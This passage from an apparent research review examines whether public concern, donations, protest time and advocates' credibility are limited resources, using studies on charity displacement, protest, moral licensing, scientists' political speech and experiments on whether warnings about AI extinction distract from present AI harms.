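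A rise in the total rules out a completely fixed budget, but *s* could still be well above zero. If donors gave $3 million per death to tornado relief and took $0.8 million of it from other charities, the total would still rise by $2.2 million. Deryugina and Marx therefore examined charities' tax filings. Charities near a tornado received about $740,000 more per death (standard error $423,000). Charities where the extra donors lived received slightly more than usual, but the increase was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study, Deryugina and Marx estimated that giving rose by just over $1 million per death, and they ruled out a displacement rate above 16 percent for charities where the extra donors lived.

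That bound is reassuring for campaigners but covers only part of the possible loss. American churches don't have to file these returns, and the test couldn't detect a fall in gifts to charities in other states. The tax data also cover only households that itemise their deductions. These are about 30 percent of households, but they make about 84 percent of individual donations and tend to be richer. People on low incomes may have much less spending to cut, so they may be more likely to pay for a new cause by dropping an old one.

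### Gifts that come early

A donor can also fund a gift to a new cause by changing when they give to an old one. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) found that major fundraising appeals increased donations to the charity making the appeal, and that donations did not later fall enough to cancel out the increase. Donations to other charities also rose at first, then dipped. An earlier version of the study followed British donors after six appeals for international disasters between 2009 and 2014, and found no net effect on donations to other charities over 20 weeks.

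A hypothetical donor shows why the length of a study matters. Priya normally gives £20 a month to a cancer charity. In the month of an earthquake appeal, she gives £30 to the appeal and £25 to the cancer charity. The next month she gives the cancer charity only £15. Over the two months it receives its usual £40 from her, and her total giving rises from £40 to £70. A researcher who looked only at the first month would conclude that the appeal had increased her giving to the cancer charity, while one who looked only at the second would conclude that it had reduced that giving by a quarter.

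Economists call the satisfaction people get from the act of giving "warm glow". In Scharf and colleagues' model, donors would show this pattern only if the glow from one gift could partly replace the glow from another, whether the other gift went to a different charity or came at a different time. So donors can see causes as substitutes without the causes losing money to each other overall. In a 2022 interview for the American Economic Association, Sarah Smith advised charities to sustain their fundraising, presumably because they may otherwise mistake an early gift for an extra one.

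The British study compared giving before and after each appeal. Deryugina and Marx could also compare places that had a tornado with places that didn't in the same year, which makes their study stronger in that respect. But the British study's weekly data showed a shift in timing that annual tax records would miss.

### Political donations and charity

The best evidence of displacement is about political donations. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2024) used records of donations to the American Red Cross and to political campaigns, and concluded from two natural experiments that the two kinds of giving replace each other. When something such as a natural disaster or a political advertisement drew people to one cause, they gave more to it and less to the other. According to a summary in UCLA Anderson Review, other consumer spending didn't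 change over the same period, as mental accounting would predict if people had a single budget for charity and politics.

This doesn't contradict the tornado results. Americans can't deduct political donations from their taxes, so a donor who gave $100 to the Red Cross instead of a Senate candidate would add $100 to the total that Deryugina and Marx measured. Some of the new money they found may therefore have come from politics, but probably not all of it, because political giving is so much smaller than charitable giving.

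For an AI campaign, the type of donation may therefore matter more than the number of causes its supporters already have. A research charity that appeals for funds after an AI accident would resemble the disaster appeals, which took little money from other charities. A committee that raises money for candidates would be asking for political donations, which seem to compete with charitable ones. Neither comparison is exact, since AI accidents don't recur seasonally as tornadoes do, and the worst disasters predicted from AI haven't happened. Gee and Meer, in a review that Deryugina and Marx quote, called the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for altruism "decidedly mixed". The results of the natural experiments are also mixed, but none found the fixed total that the limited-concern claim requires.

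### One afternoon, several causes

Time is harder to study than money because people don't report it on their tax returns. But if the hours people give to politics were fixed, protest in general couldn't become more common. *Protest in Trump's America* (Fisher, 2026) reports that in a spring 2026 survey of more than 23,000 Americans, 16 percent said they had taken part in a protest and another 28 percent said they wanted to. A different poll in 2018 found that 12 percent had protested since Donald Trump first took office. The two polls asked about different periods, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

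The 28 percent are more relevant to a new campaign than the 16 percent, because they have the motive and haven't acted on it. Some surely lack the time, but having no one to take part with may matter just as much. *Why do people protest?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 60 years of research, which found that social connections and interest in politics drive people to protest more than personal grievances, anger or mistrust of the government do. This suggests a campaign might gain more from getting supporters to bring a friend than from making the public angrier.

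A march also differs from a donation because one afternoon can serve several causes. Hundreds of thousands of people joined the Women's March in Washington on 21 January 2017. For *Intersectionality takes it to the streets* (Fisher, Dow and Ray, 2017), researchers approached every fifth person in the crowd and collected 528 questionnaires. Only 43 people refused. Respondents could list as many issues as they liked when asked what had motivated them to come, and they listed 2.74 on average. Women's rights was the most common, named by 53 percent, but 23 percent named the environment, 22 percent social welfare and 15 percent immigration.

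If Ruth marched for women's rights, the environment and health care, she didn't have to divide her four hours among them, and no cause got a smaller crowd because she cared about the other two. The march may even have been larger because it had more than 400 partner organisations. Fisher and colleagues believe it was, though they had no narrower march on the same day to compare it with.

They also tested which motives went together. Marchers who named racial justice were more likely to name each of eight other issues, including immigration and labour. Those who named the environment were more likely to name peace, social welfare and equality, but not racial justice or immigration. Only 29 marchers in this analysis named peace, but 79 percent of them also named the environment, compared with 25 percent of all marchers analysed. Some of these links probably exist because some people write longer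 lists. The missing links are more informative, because long lists would tend to connect every issue with every other.

In *Hybrid activism*, Heaney and Rojas (2014) studied organisations in the American movement against the wars that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some were purely antiwar, while others were hybrids, such as feminist peace groups, that were also tied to another movement or identity. People who had been active in other movements were more likely than newcomers to join the hybrids. The hybrids were also more central in the network of contacts between groups and brought significantly more people to demonstrations.

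This is evidence that experience in one movement can lead people into another. It doesn't show that they did more in total, because a feminist who joined a peace group may have gone to fewer feminist meetings. It also doesn't show that any single-issue group would recruit more people by adding a second issue, because groups that already had contacts in two movements had more people to call.

### Why activists are poor evidence about everyone else

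Interviews with marchers are a poor test of Premise 3, that persuadable citizens have nothing to spare, because people at a march had at least a free afternoon. Such interviews also overrepresent regular protesters. Suppose 90 people each go to one march a year and 10 people each go to ten. The regulars are a tenth of the marchers but account for 100 of the 190 attendances, so a researcher who interviewed people at random across all the marches would be talking to a regular 53 percent of the time. Someone who concluded from these interviews that protesters can easily support five causes would mostly be describing the regulars.

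First-time protesters are better evidence. At the Women's March, 35 percent of those surveyed had never protested before, and another 25 percent hadn't protested for at least five years. An early AP report on the survey put the share who hadn't protested in the past five years at about 56 percent, compared with 38 percent at the 2014 People's Climate March in New York. Many of the marchers therefore can't have taken the time from another protest movement, at least not a recent one. On Bluesky, too, some of the people who reposted about the Iran war had reposted very little about earlier conflicts.

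But even the first-timers already had a firm view of the president they were protesting against. About 90 percent of the marchers leaned left, about 90 percent had voted for Hillary Clinton, and more than 86 percent had a degree. Someone with no settled opinion about AI may have a very different amount of free time, and probably has fewer friends who would take them to a march.

Large marches don't even represent protesters well. Fisher found that people aged 18 to 29 were the most likely in the national survey to have protested in the past year, but the crowds at the biggest marches against the second Trump administration tend to be older. Younger marchers give more priority to issues such as racial justice and opposition to the war in Gaza. An organiser who sees few young people at one of those big marches might wrongly conclude that they are too busy or tired to protest, when they are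 protesting about something else.

To find out whether a new cause takes time from old ones, researchers would need to invite a random selection of undecided people to an AI meeting and have everyone, invited or not, keep time diaries for some months. The new cause would be taking time from old ones if the invited people spent less time on other causes than the rest did, but not if they only watched less television.

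### Whether one small act makes people feel finished

A person with free evenings may still stop after one act. Weber's single action bias, in which the first step relieves the worry that prompted it, would make people stop even if they had no other cause to give to. Her evidence from farmers is only suggestive.

A related idea is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good may feel they have earned the right to do less good afterwards, or even to behave badly. Unlike relief from worry, licensing could reduce what people do for other causes. If signing an AI petition relieves Ruth's worry about AI, she will do less about AI but just as much about the climate. If signing makes her feel she has earned the right to do less good, she could do less for any cause, for example by skipping her climate group that month.

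The experimental evidence for licensing is weaker than it first appeared. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found a small-to-medium average effect (*d* = 0.31). But journals are more likely to publish positive results, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this and found a considerably smaller effect, possibly close to zero. One well-known experiment had also found that people who shopped for environmentally friendly products were more likely to cheat afterwards, but *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Kohlová, 2019) reports three failed attempts to replicate that result.

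Some people have long argued that one act can also lead to more. A person who has signed one petition may begin to think of herself as someone who cares about AI, and then act accordingly. Researchers call any influence of one act on a later one behavioural spillover, which is positive if people do more and negative if they do less.

Maki, Carrico and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (2019). Encouraging people to do one thing for the environment slightly strengthened their intention to do others, but the average effect on whether they did them was close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative. Positive spillover was more likely when the two acts were similar and when the encouragement appealed to people's own reasons for acting.

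Campaigners who survey their supporters can be misled by the gap between what people intend to do and what they do. Someone who has just signed a petition may sincerely say that she will come to a meeting and then stay at home. She might have stayed at home without the petition too, so her absence isn't evidence that signing it satisfied her. An average effect near zero could also hide the fact that some people did more and others did less.

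That variation may depend partly on whether other people see the first act. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) found that people who made a small gesture of support in private went on to help more than those who made it in public. They suggest that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one makes people think about whether the cause matches their values. If this holds for AI campaigns, a badge on a social media profile would lead to less further help than a private letter to a representative.

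### When an easy remedy weakens support for a costly one

Effects on policy support are a separate matter, because supporting a law takes no time or money until the law passes. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy. People were less likely to support a carbon tax when a nudge was also available, in this case a rule that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

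The participants hadn't done anything for the climate, so they can't have felt that they had done their part. Hagmann and colleagues attribute the drop in support for the tax to false hope that the nudge could solve the problem at little cost. The drop disappeared when they told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less expensive. People who learned this still liked the nudge. If the participants had run out of concern for the climate, a fact about the nudge should not have restored their support for the tax.

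People's own actions can have a similar effect. In large survey experiments in Japan, Werfel asked a random group to report the energy they had saved since the Fukushima nuclear accident. This group became less willing to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among those who had done more. The effect depends on people believing that enough progress has been made, according to the 2017 paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*. The experiments only reminded people of past actions, so they measured the effect of thinking about those actions, not of performing them.

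Other researchers have found little or no harm. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, concluded that a focus on personal sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Weber coined the term single action bias. Their conclusion is compatible with the findings of harm if people withdraw support for a policy mainly when they come to believe that something else will solve the problem.

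A voter who thinks an AI company's voluntary safety pledge is enough may see less need for a law, however worried she was before she heard about the pledge. Researchers could test this with an experiment modelled on the carbon-tax studies. They would describe the pledge to everyone, tell a random half how little it binds the company, and then ask both halves about the law.

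## Credibility: what an advocate loses by speaking on other causes

An AI campaigner can lack credibility even with listeners who have plenty of concern left. Campaigners easily confuse this limit with a limit on public concern, because both seem to be reasons to stick to one issue. Changing the speaker would show which limit applies. Suppose Ruth hears about AI from one campaigner and about housing from another. Housing still competes with AI if her concern is limited, but the AI campaigner loses nothing if the problem is credibility. A movement that lacked credibility could therefore leave housing to a separate organisation, but that wouldn't help if the public had no concern left.

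### The astronomer and the zoning rules

The July 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* begins with an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it. She also posts constantly about zoning. She may be right about zoning, but her audience starts to wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention left for anything else.

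The strength of this inference depends on how unusual her behaviour is. Let *p* be the probability a listener first gives to her being sincere. Let *s* be the share of sincere people in her position who would post about other causes, and *t* the share of insincere ones who would. After seeing the posts, the listener should put the probability of sincerity at

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

With invented figures of *p* = 0.8, *s* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.6, the probability falls from 80 to 67 percent. But if nearly everyone on social media comments on everything, so that *s* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.95, it falls only to 79 percent. The essay criticizes leading figures in AI safety for constantly posting about other subjects, but a listener who knows how common this is among all kinds of people should learn little from it.

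Someone who agrees with the astronomer about zoning could still doubt the asteroid. The rest of the essay relies on a different mechanism, in which listeners dislike the extra opinions. Its argument has five steps:

1. AI safety can't stay out of politics, because it asks governments for regulation and treaties.
2. Some politics is "load-bearing", meaning that the mission requires it. Everything else, such as opinions on the Middle East, immigration or feminism, is "hobby politics".
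3. Hobby politics costs credibility with people who don't already agree with the movement, and everyone in the movement draws on the same credibility.
4. A message with universal appeal, such as that nobody wants humanity to die, doesn't prevent this.
5. Advocates should therefore do the politics that the mission requires and no more.

The essay then proposes three rules. Organisations should be formally nonpartisan, making no endorsements, except perhaps ones related to AI safety, and taking no official positions on other subjects. The more public an individual's role is, the quieter they should be about their other causes. The movement should cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

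### The climate precedent and the replies

The evidence for the fourth step is the history of climate politics. According to the essay, climate campaigners had a universal message, but the issue still became partisan. Carbon taxes and drilling restrictions threatened certain industries, which spent decades and billions making climate look like a left-wing cause. Proposed remedies such as regulation and international coordination also resembled what the left already wanted. Climate activists then took positions on many other causes, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate was part of a package they disliked.

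The industries and the remedies would have had their effect even if climate activists had spoken only about climate. The essay gives no evidence of how much the activists' other opinions added. Estimating that would require a comparison, such as a country where climate activists kept to their subject. Staying silent about housing also would not make the demands of AI safety itself sound less partisan. The essay concedes that they sound partisan, since regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and beating China sounds right-wing.

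One commenter called this history too simple, citing figures that put support for climate action at almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party. The commenter thought environmentalism suggested that AI safety would divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. If so, an advocate who avoided every quarrel between left and right would still lose nationalists by calling for a treaty.

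Another commenter wanted the movement to join the left, which the commenter said has opposed building AI for years. The commenter also said that by keeping away from the left, the movement had let safety-minded people join AI companies as "enablers". The essayist replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes it an awkward ally for people who expect AI to transform the world. The essayist also argued that a movement expecting catastrophe soon needs the party in power, and named Republicans who are seriously worried about AI, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. The two disagree partly about whom the movement has to persuade. If the left could pass the necessary laws alone, credibility with Republicans would matter much less.

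A further reply, in a later copy of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, challenges the line between load-bearing and hobby politics. Its writer thinks AI is most likely to kill everyone by first creating an extreme imbalance of power, such as a dictatorship. If so, being wary of powerful people is part of the mission. Another commenter noted that many people in AI safety think these causes share a single root. So advocates can't agree on which causes are load-bearing unless they agree on how the catastrophe would happen. Listeners may not know the theory, so someone who campaigns against monopolies because she fears an AI dictatorship will seem to most people to have a second cause.

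One commenter applied the essay's argument to two activists. To the commenter, Greta Thunberg seemed to have dropped climate change for other subjects, which made her earlier alarm puzzling. Richard Stallman, best known as a free software campaigner, posts about everything from child development to foreign politics, but he also posts about the climate almost every day. The commenter had no doubt that Stallman still considers climate change an existential threat, and supposed that he had done what he could about it and was spending his remaining time on other things. This suggests that neglecting the main cause does more damage than adding others. But the commenter chose these two activists because they came to mind, and the essay is about listeners who don't yet agree. The essayist replied that Stallman had repeatedly harmed his own causes by communicating badly, which is a different fault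 from taking up too many causes.

### Idiosyncrasy credits and weirdness points

The idea that people have a limited allowance for unpopular behaviour long predates the AI debate. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Hollander (1958) wanted to explain why leaders seem both to obey their group's norms and to change them. He proposed that group members build up good impressions of one another, which he called idiosyncrasy credit. He defined a person's credit as how far they can depart from the group's expectations before the group punishes them. People earn credit by being good at what the group does, by conforming early on, and through qualities such as friendliness or status outside the group. They lose it by deviating, and the group no longer considers them members if their credit reaches zero.

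Hollander predicted that a newcomer who conforms first can deviate more later. He also predicted that high-status members lose less credit for the same deviation. For example, a respected member with 10 credits might lose one for an act that would lose a marginal member two of her three. A leader whom the group expects to innovate can even lose status by failing to do so. But leaders have less freedom to deviate from what the group expects of their role. Applied to AI, this would mean that a celebrated computer scientist can voice more odd opinions than an unknown campaigner without losing credibility, except where those opinions conflict with what people expect of scientists, such as impartiality.

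Hollander offered this as a theory and did not test it in the paper. It fits conversation within a group better than appeals to strangers. He thought the idea could apply to a whole society, but a person has a separate balance of credit in each group, as *Can you gain weirdness points* also points out. An opinion that loses an AI researcher credit with Republican voters may gain her some among her colleagues, whom she hears from most, so she could easily misjudge the loss.

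The version best known in AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Robin Hanson had advised contrarians to choose a few battles and conform in most other ways. In *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, Wildeford (2014) compared this to keeping within an "idiosyncrasy budget". He predicted that your friends will resist if you urge them to give half their income to an AI safety institute, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders, but that you will have much more success if you choose just one of these. His explanation was the halo effect, in which one impression of a person colours the rest, so a strange belief seems more normal when the person who holds it is normal in most ways.

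Wildeford was sceptical of his own evidence and asked for more research. Readers objected that the number of points isn't fixed, and that some people listen more readily to someone who shares one of their unorthodox beliefs. He accepted that people can earn points as well as spend them, which brings his account close to Hollander's. In 2022, he commented that effective altruism now had enough credibility to be weird, and that he was unsure whether his essay had done more good than harm.

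Weirdness also differs from partisanship. Nearly everyone finds it strange to freeze the dead, whereas a partisan opinion pleases some listeners and annoys others. *The economy of weirdness* (2015) points out that people tend to like or dislike political causes as a set. Suppose an advocate has 1,000 followers and half leave when she gives her first political opinion. If her second opinion divides people independently of the first, she loses half of the remaining 500 and keeps 250. If the same people dislike both opinions, she loses nobody when she gives the second. On this model, an advocate has the most to lose from the first opinion that reveals her side. That supports the essay's advice for a movement that still has listeners on both sides, but not the idea that every further opinion does about the same damage.

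Some campaigners think AI groups already worry too much about how they look. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most laypeople and policymakers have not heard of the risk of extinction, so AI policy groups shouldn't act as if the main obstacle were persuasion. He wrote in February, months before Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the risk to a much larger audience. He is arguing for speaking plainly about the main cause, which a group can do while keeping quiet about others.

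### Scientists who advocate policies

The closest evidence on how political speech affects an expert's credibility comes from experiments about scientists. John Kotcher and colleagues showed a nationally representative sample of American adults Facebook statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a recent finding to advocacy of policies. PsyPost (2017) reports that in five of six cases, neither the scientist's credibility nor that of other climate scientists suffered. *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017) quotes the researchers' conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" for certain forms of advocacy.

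The exception was a statement in favour of nuclear power. It was about a remedy for climate change, so it would presumably count as load-bearing in the essay's terms. If listeners disliked advocacy itself, the other policy statements should have hurt credibility too. More likely, some listeners disliked this particular policy or didn't expect a climate scientist to support it, though we can't tell which from one statement.

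Kotcher's experiment supports the assumption that an expert can usually take political positions on her own subject without losing credibility. It can't show what happens when she speaks on a different subject, because the fictional scientist never did. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the findings, warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything without thinking of the repercussions, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

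### *Nature* endorses a president

Endorsing a candidate is much riskier. In 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. In summer 2021, Zhang ran an experiment on 4,260 Americans, reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

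Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, trust that it was well informed rose by only 0.11, and trust that it was unbiased showed no statistically significant change. In an audience split equally between the two groups, trust that the journal was well informed would therefore fall by about 0.37 standard deviations on average.

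The loss also changed what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, the survey offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement, 37 percent asked for the article from *Nature*. Among those who had, the figure was 14 points lower. The endorsement did little for Biden in return, since Zhang found little evidence that it changed anyone's view of which candidate was better at handling the pandemic or using science.

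Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who already believed the journal had made one. This fits the idea that a political opinion loses the most trust when it first reveals someone's side. Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists in general, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower on being informed and 0.16 lower on being unbiased. This gives some support to the essay's claim that a movement shares its credibility, although the loss was only about a fifth as large as *Nature*'s. A little-known AI group would probably do less damage to its allies, since people are less likely to see it as representing the whole field.

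Lower trust in the journal did not noticeably weaken its message on another subject. Participants read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew of the endorsement were about as likely to believe in human-caused climate change as those who did not. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations, and the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.14. But most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before 2021. A warning about AI might depend more on trust in whoever gives it, because fewer people have settled views on AI.

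*Nature* judged the candidates on the pandemic and their attitude to science, subjects a scientific journal might reasonably address, so its endorsement was partisan but not really about a second cause. An AI group that endorsed a candidate for her record on AI would be doing much the same. The essay's first rule allows this kind of endorsement as an exception, so Zhang's results are a stronger argument against the exception than for the rest of the rule. A group might still accept the loss of trust to reward a politician who had helped it, and the experiment didn't measure the benefit of doing so. Participants also answered questions only once, so the experiment can't show how long the distrust lasted.

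### Scientists' politics on Twitter

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) studied individual scientists, who resemble AI advocates more than a journal does. They asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented scientists. Each profile included a Twitter biography and a real tweet, which together suggested that the scientist was a strong or moderate Democrat, a strong or moderate Republican, or politically neutral. They randomly varied the scientist's sex, field, seniority and university. The table shows how credible people found each scientist compared with the neutral one.

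| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

On average, every partisan scientist lost credibility, and those with stronger views lost more. Most of the loss came from the other party. Democrats didn't mark down scientists who agreed with them, as they should have if people took any political comment as a sign that a scientist wasn't serious about science. Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral scientist, but they marked down the strong Republican, so agreement didn't always protect a scientist's credibility. None of these scientists claimed that the world was in danger, which is the claim that makes the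 astronomer's interest in zoning look odd.

Another comparison by Alabrese and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when an advocate takes up a second cause. They assigned scientists' fields at random, so a political tweet about economics, for example, sometimes came from a social scientist and sometimes from someone in another discipline. They found no evidence that scientists whose field matched the tweet were more or less credible than the others. This counts against the idea that straying from one's subject in itself reduces credibility. It isn't decisive, because the experiment wasn't designed for that question, and participants may have been so influenced by the politics stated in a scientist's biography that they didn't notice whether the tweet fitted the field.

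Most of the 128 scientists in one survey thought it acceptable to give political opinions within one's expertise but inappropriate outside it. They also guessed that political posts would reduce the public's trust in a scientist by 30 percent, nearly twice the 16.6 percent that the experiment found. In Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, Kotcher described strong pressure within science against anything that looks like advocacy. Scientists under that pressure may mistake their colleagues' disapproval for the public's.

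Another task tested how the political content of an economist's research affected credibility, separately from the economist's own politics. Some participants saw an economist who posted about abstract theory, and others saw one who posted about new research showing that certain policies harm migrants' health. Republicans found the economist with the migration research 12 percent less credible. Their rating fell a further 5 percent when the economist's biography hinted at left-wing views ("advocate for equality") and rose 5 percent when it hinted at right-wing views ("proud patriot"). Among Democrats, the migration research raised credibility by 8.6 percent, but the patriotic biography cancelled that gain.

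So Republicans reacted more strongly to the research, which was the economist's job, than to the added sign of political identity. If AI works the same way, a campaigner who calls for regulation could lose more trust among its opponents through that demand than through her opinions on other subjects, and keeping quiet about those subjects would not win that trust back. The result gives more support to the essay's third rule. Republicans received an unwelcome message better from someone who seemed to be on their side, which is a reason to find conservative advocates for AI safety. But the same advocate may do worse with Democrats, so a movement that wants to reach both groups probably needs different people to address them.

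Newer work has strengthened the case against partisanship more than the case against speaking on a second cause. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) again found, in a revised version of *Politicized scientists* with 4,000 American respondents, that stronger political posts reduced credibility more. *Science Shouldn’t Be Political* (2026) concludes that scientists should avoid political involvement except in rare cases where the benefit to science exceeds the loss of public trust. That is sensible advice about endorsing candidates, but Kotcher's results suggest it is too cautious about advocating policies.

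### A second cause that no party owns

Most of this evidence is about opinions that reveal which party the speaker supports. It gives an AI advocate good reason not to endorse candidates or post strongly partisan views if she wants to persuade people on both sides. We can learn much less from it about an advocate who also campaigns for malaria nets, or for new housing in a town where each party is split over it. The essay's thesis covers those causes too, but its main evidence for them is the case of the astronomer.

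The experiments also concern scientists, whom many people expect to be impartial. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that Germans strongly supported basing decisions about the pandemic on science (81 percent agreed in April 2020) but were more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics. People already expect a campaigner to want something from the government, so she may lose less trust than a scientist would by expressing a political opinion. Or she may have less trust to begin with, so that losing some could hurt her more.

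A direct test would show some participants only a campaigner's warning about AI. Others would also see her campaign for organ donation, for a cause their own party favours, or for one it opposes. If the organ donation posts made her warning less believable, the astronomer's problem would be real. If only the opposed cause did, participants would be reacting to her politics. A final group could see the organ donation posts under someone else's name. If this group also became less interested in AI, the campaigner's credibility couldn't be the reason, and a limit on participants' own attention or concern would be more likely.

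## Whether warnings about AI extinction reduce concern about AI's present harms

A campaigner who speaks only about AI still has to choose which dangers to mention. AI systems already make biased decisions, spread false information and replace some workers. Many researchers also fear that more capable systems could cause human extinction. If public concern about AI is limited, warnings about extinction could reduce concern about its present harms.

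Critics of the AI safety movement say that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. Before 2023, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews with experts, had already suggested that stories about superintelligence may distract from "the pressing issues of the day". The idea became a public dispute in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development that March, and in May leading scientists and chief executives signed a statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

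### The case on each side

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors answered the March letter with a statement calling for a focus on concrete, short-term risks (*Setting the AI Agenda*). In June, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was diverting attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. *Nature* argued in an editorial that talk of AI destroying humanity benefits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms they already cause. A company might well prefer a debate about hypothetical systems to one about the products it sells today. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

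Few critics explained how concern would shift. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focusing on one problem. They were worried about neglect of problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics, but attention could shift from one danger of AI to another in the same way.

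The philosopher Huw Price, replying to *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already proposed some connections, arguing that existing AI could affect the danger from other recognised threats to humanity. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods made a deadly pandemic harder to contain, someone who feared extinction would have good reason to fight misinformation now.

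*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. Critics say that talk of extinction led to hype, investment and a prominent role for technology executives, and that these distract from present harms. The hype is real, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for it than talk of extinction. Even if such talk did increase investment, that needn't make anyone neglect bias. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms, but a campaigner can avoid talking about it that way.

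"Distraction" can mean that individuals become less concerned about present harms, that news organisations report them less, or that policymakers and funders move staff, laws and money away from them. Any one of these could happen without the others. For example, readers might care about bias as much as ever while newspapers printed less about it.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. They recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples by sex and ideology.

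Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts: one group about existential threats from AI, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a problem (capability), how likely the problem was to happen within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it did (impact). The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group.

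| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability: existential risks | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
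| Capability: immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After the adjustment, there is good evidence that the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are also positive, although only one is statistically significant. If concern about AI were a fixed quantity, most of the seven should have been negative.

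The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed significance after adjustment. Study 3 didn't reproduce the fall, but its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated here from the unadjusted *P* value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall is still possible. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05. The two estimates also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Differences in design may explain some of the gap. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in that study rated only one statement of each kind, while participants in Study 3 rated all of them.

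If the fall was real, it may have been a contrast effect. Someone who has just read about human extinction may call a biased hiring system less significant than they otherwise would, but still want as much done about it.

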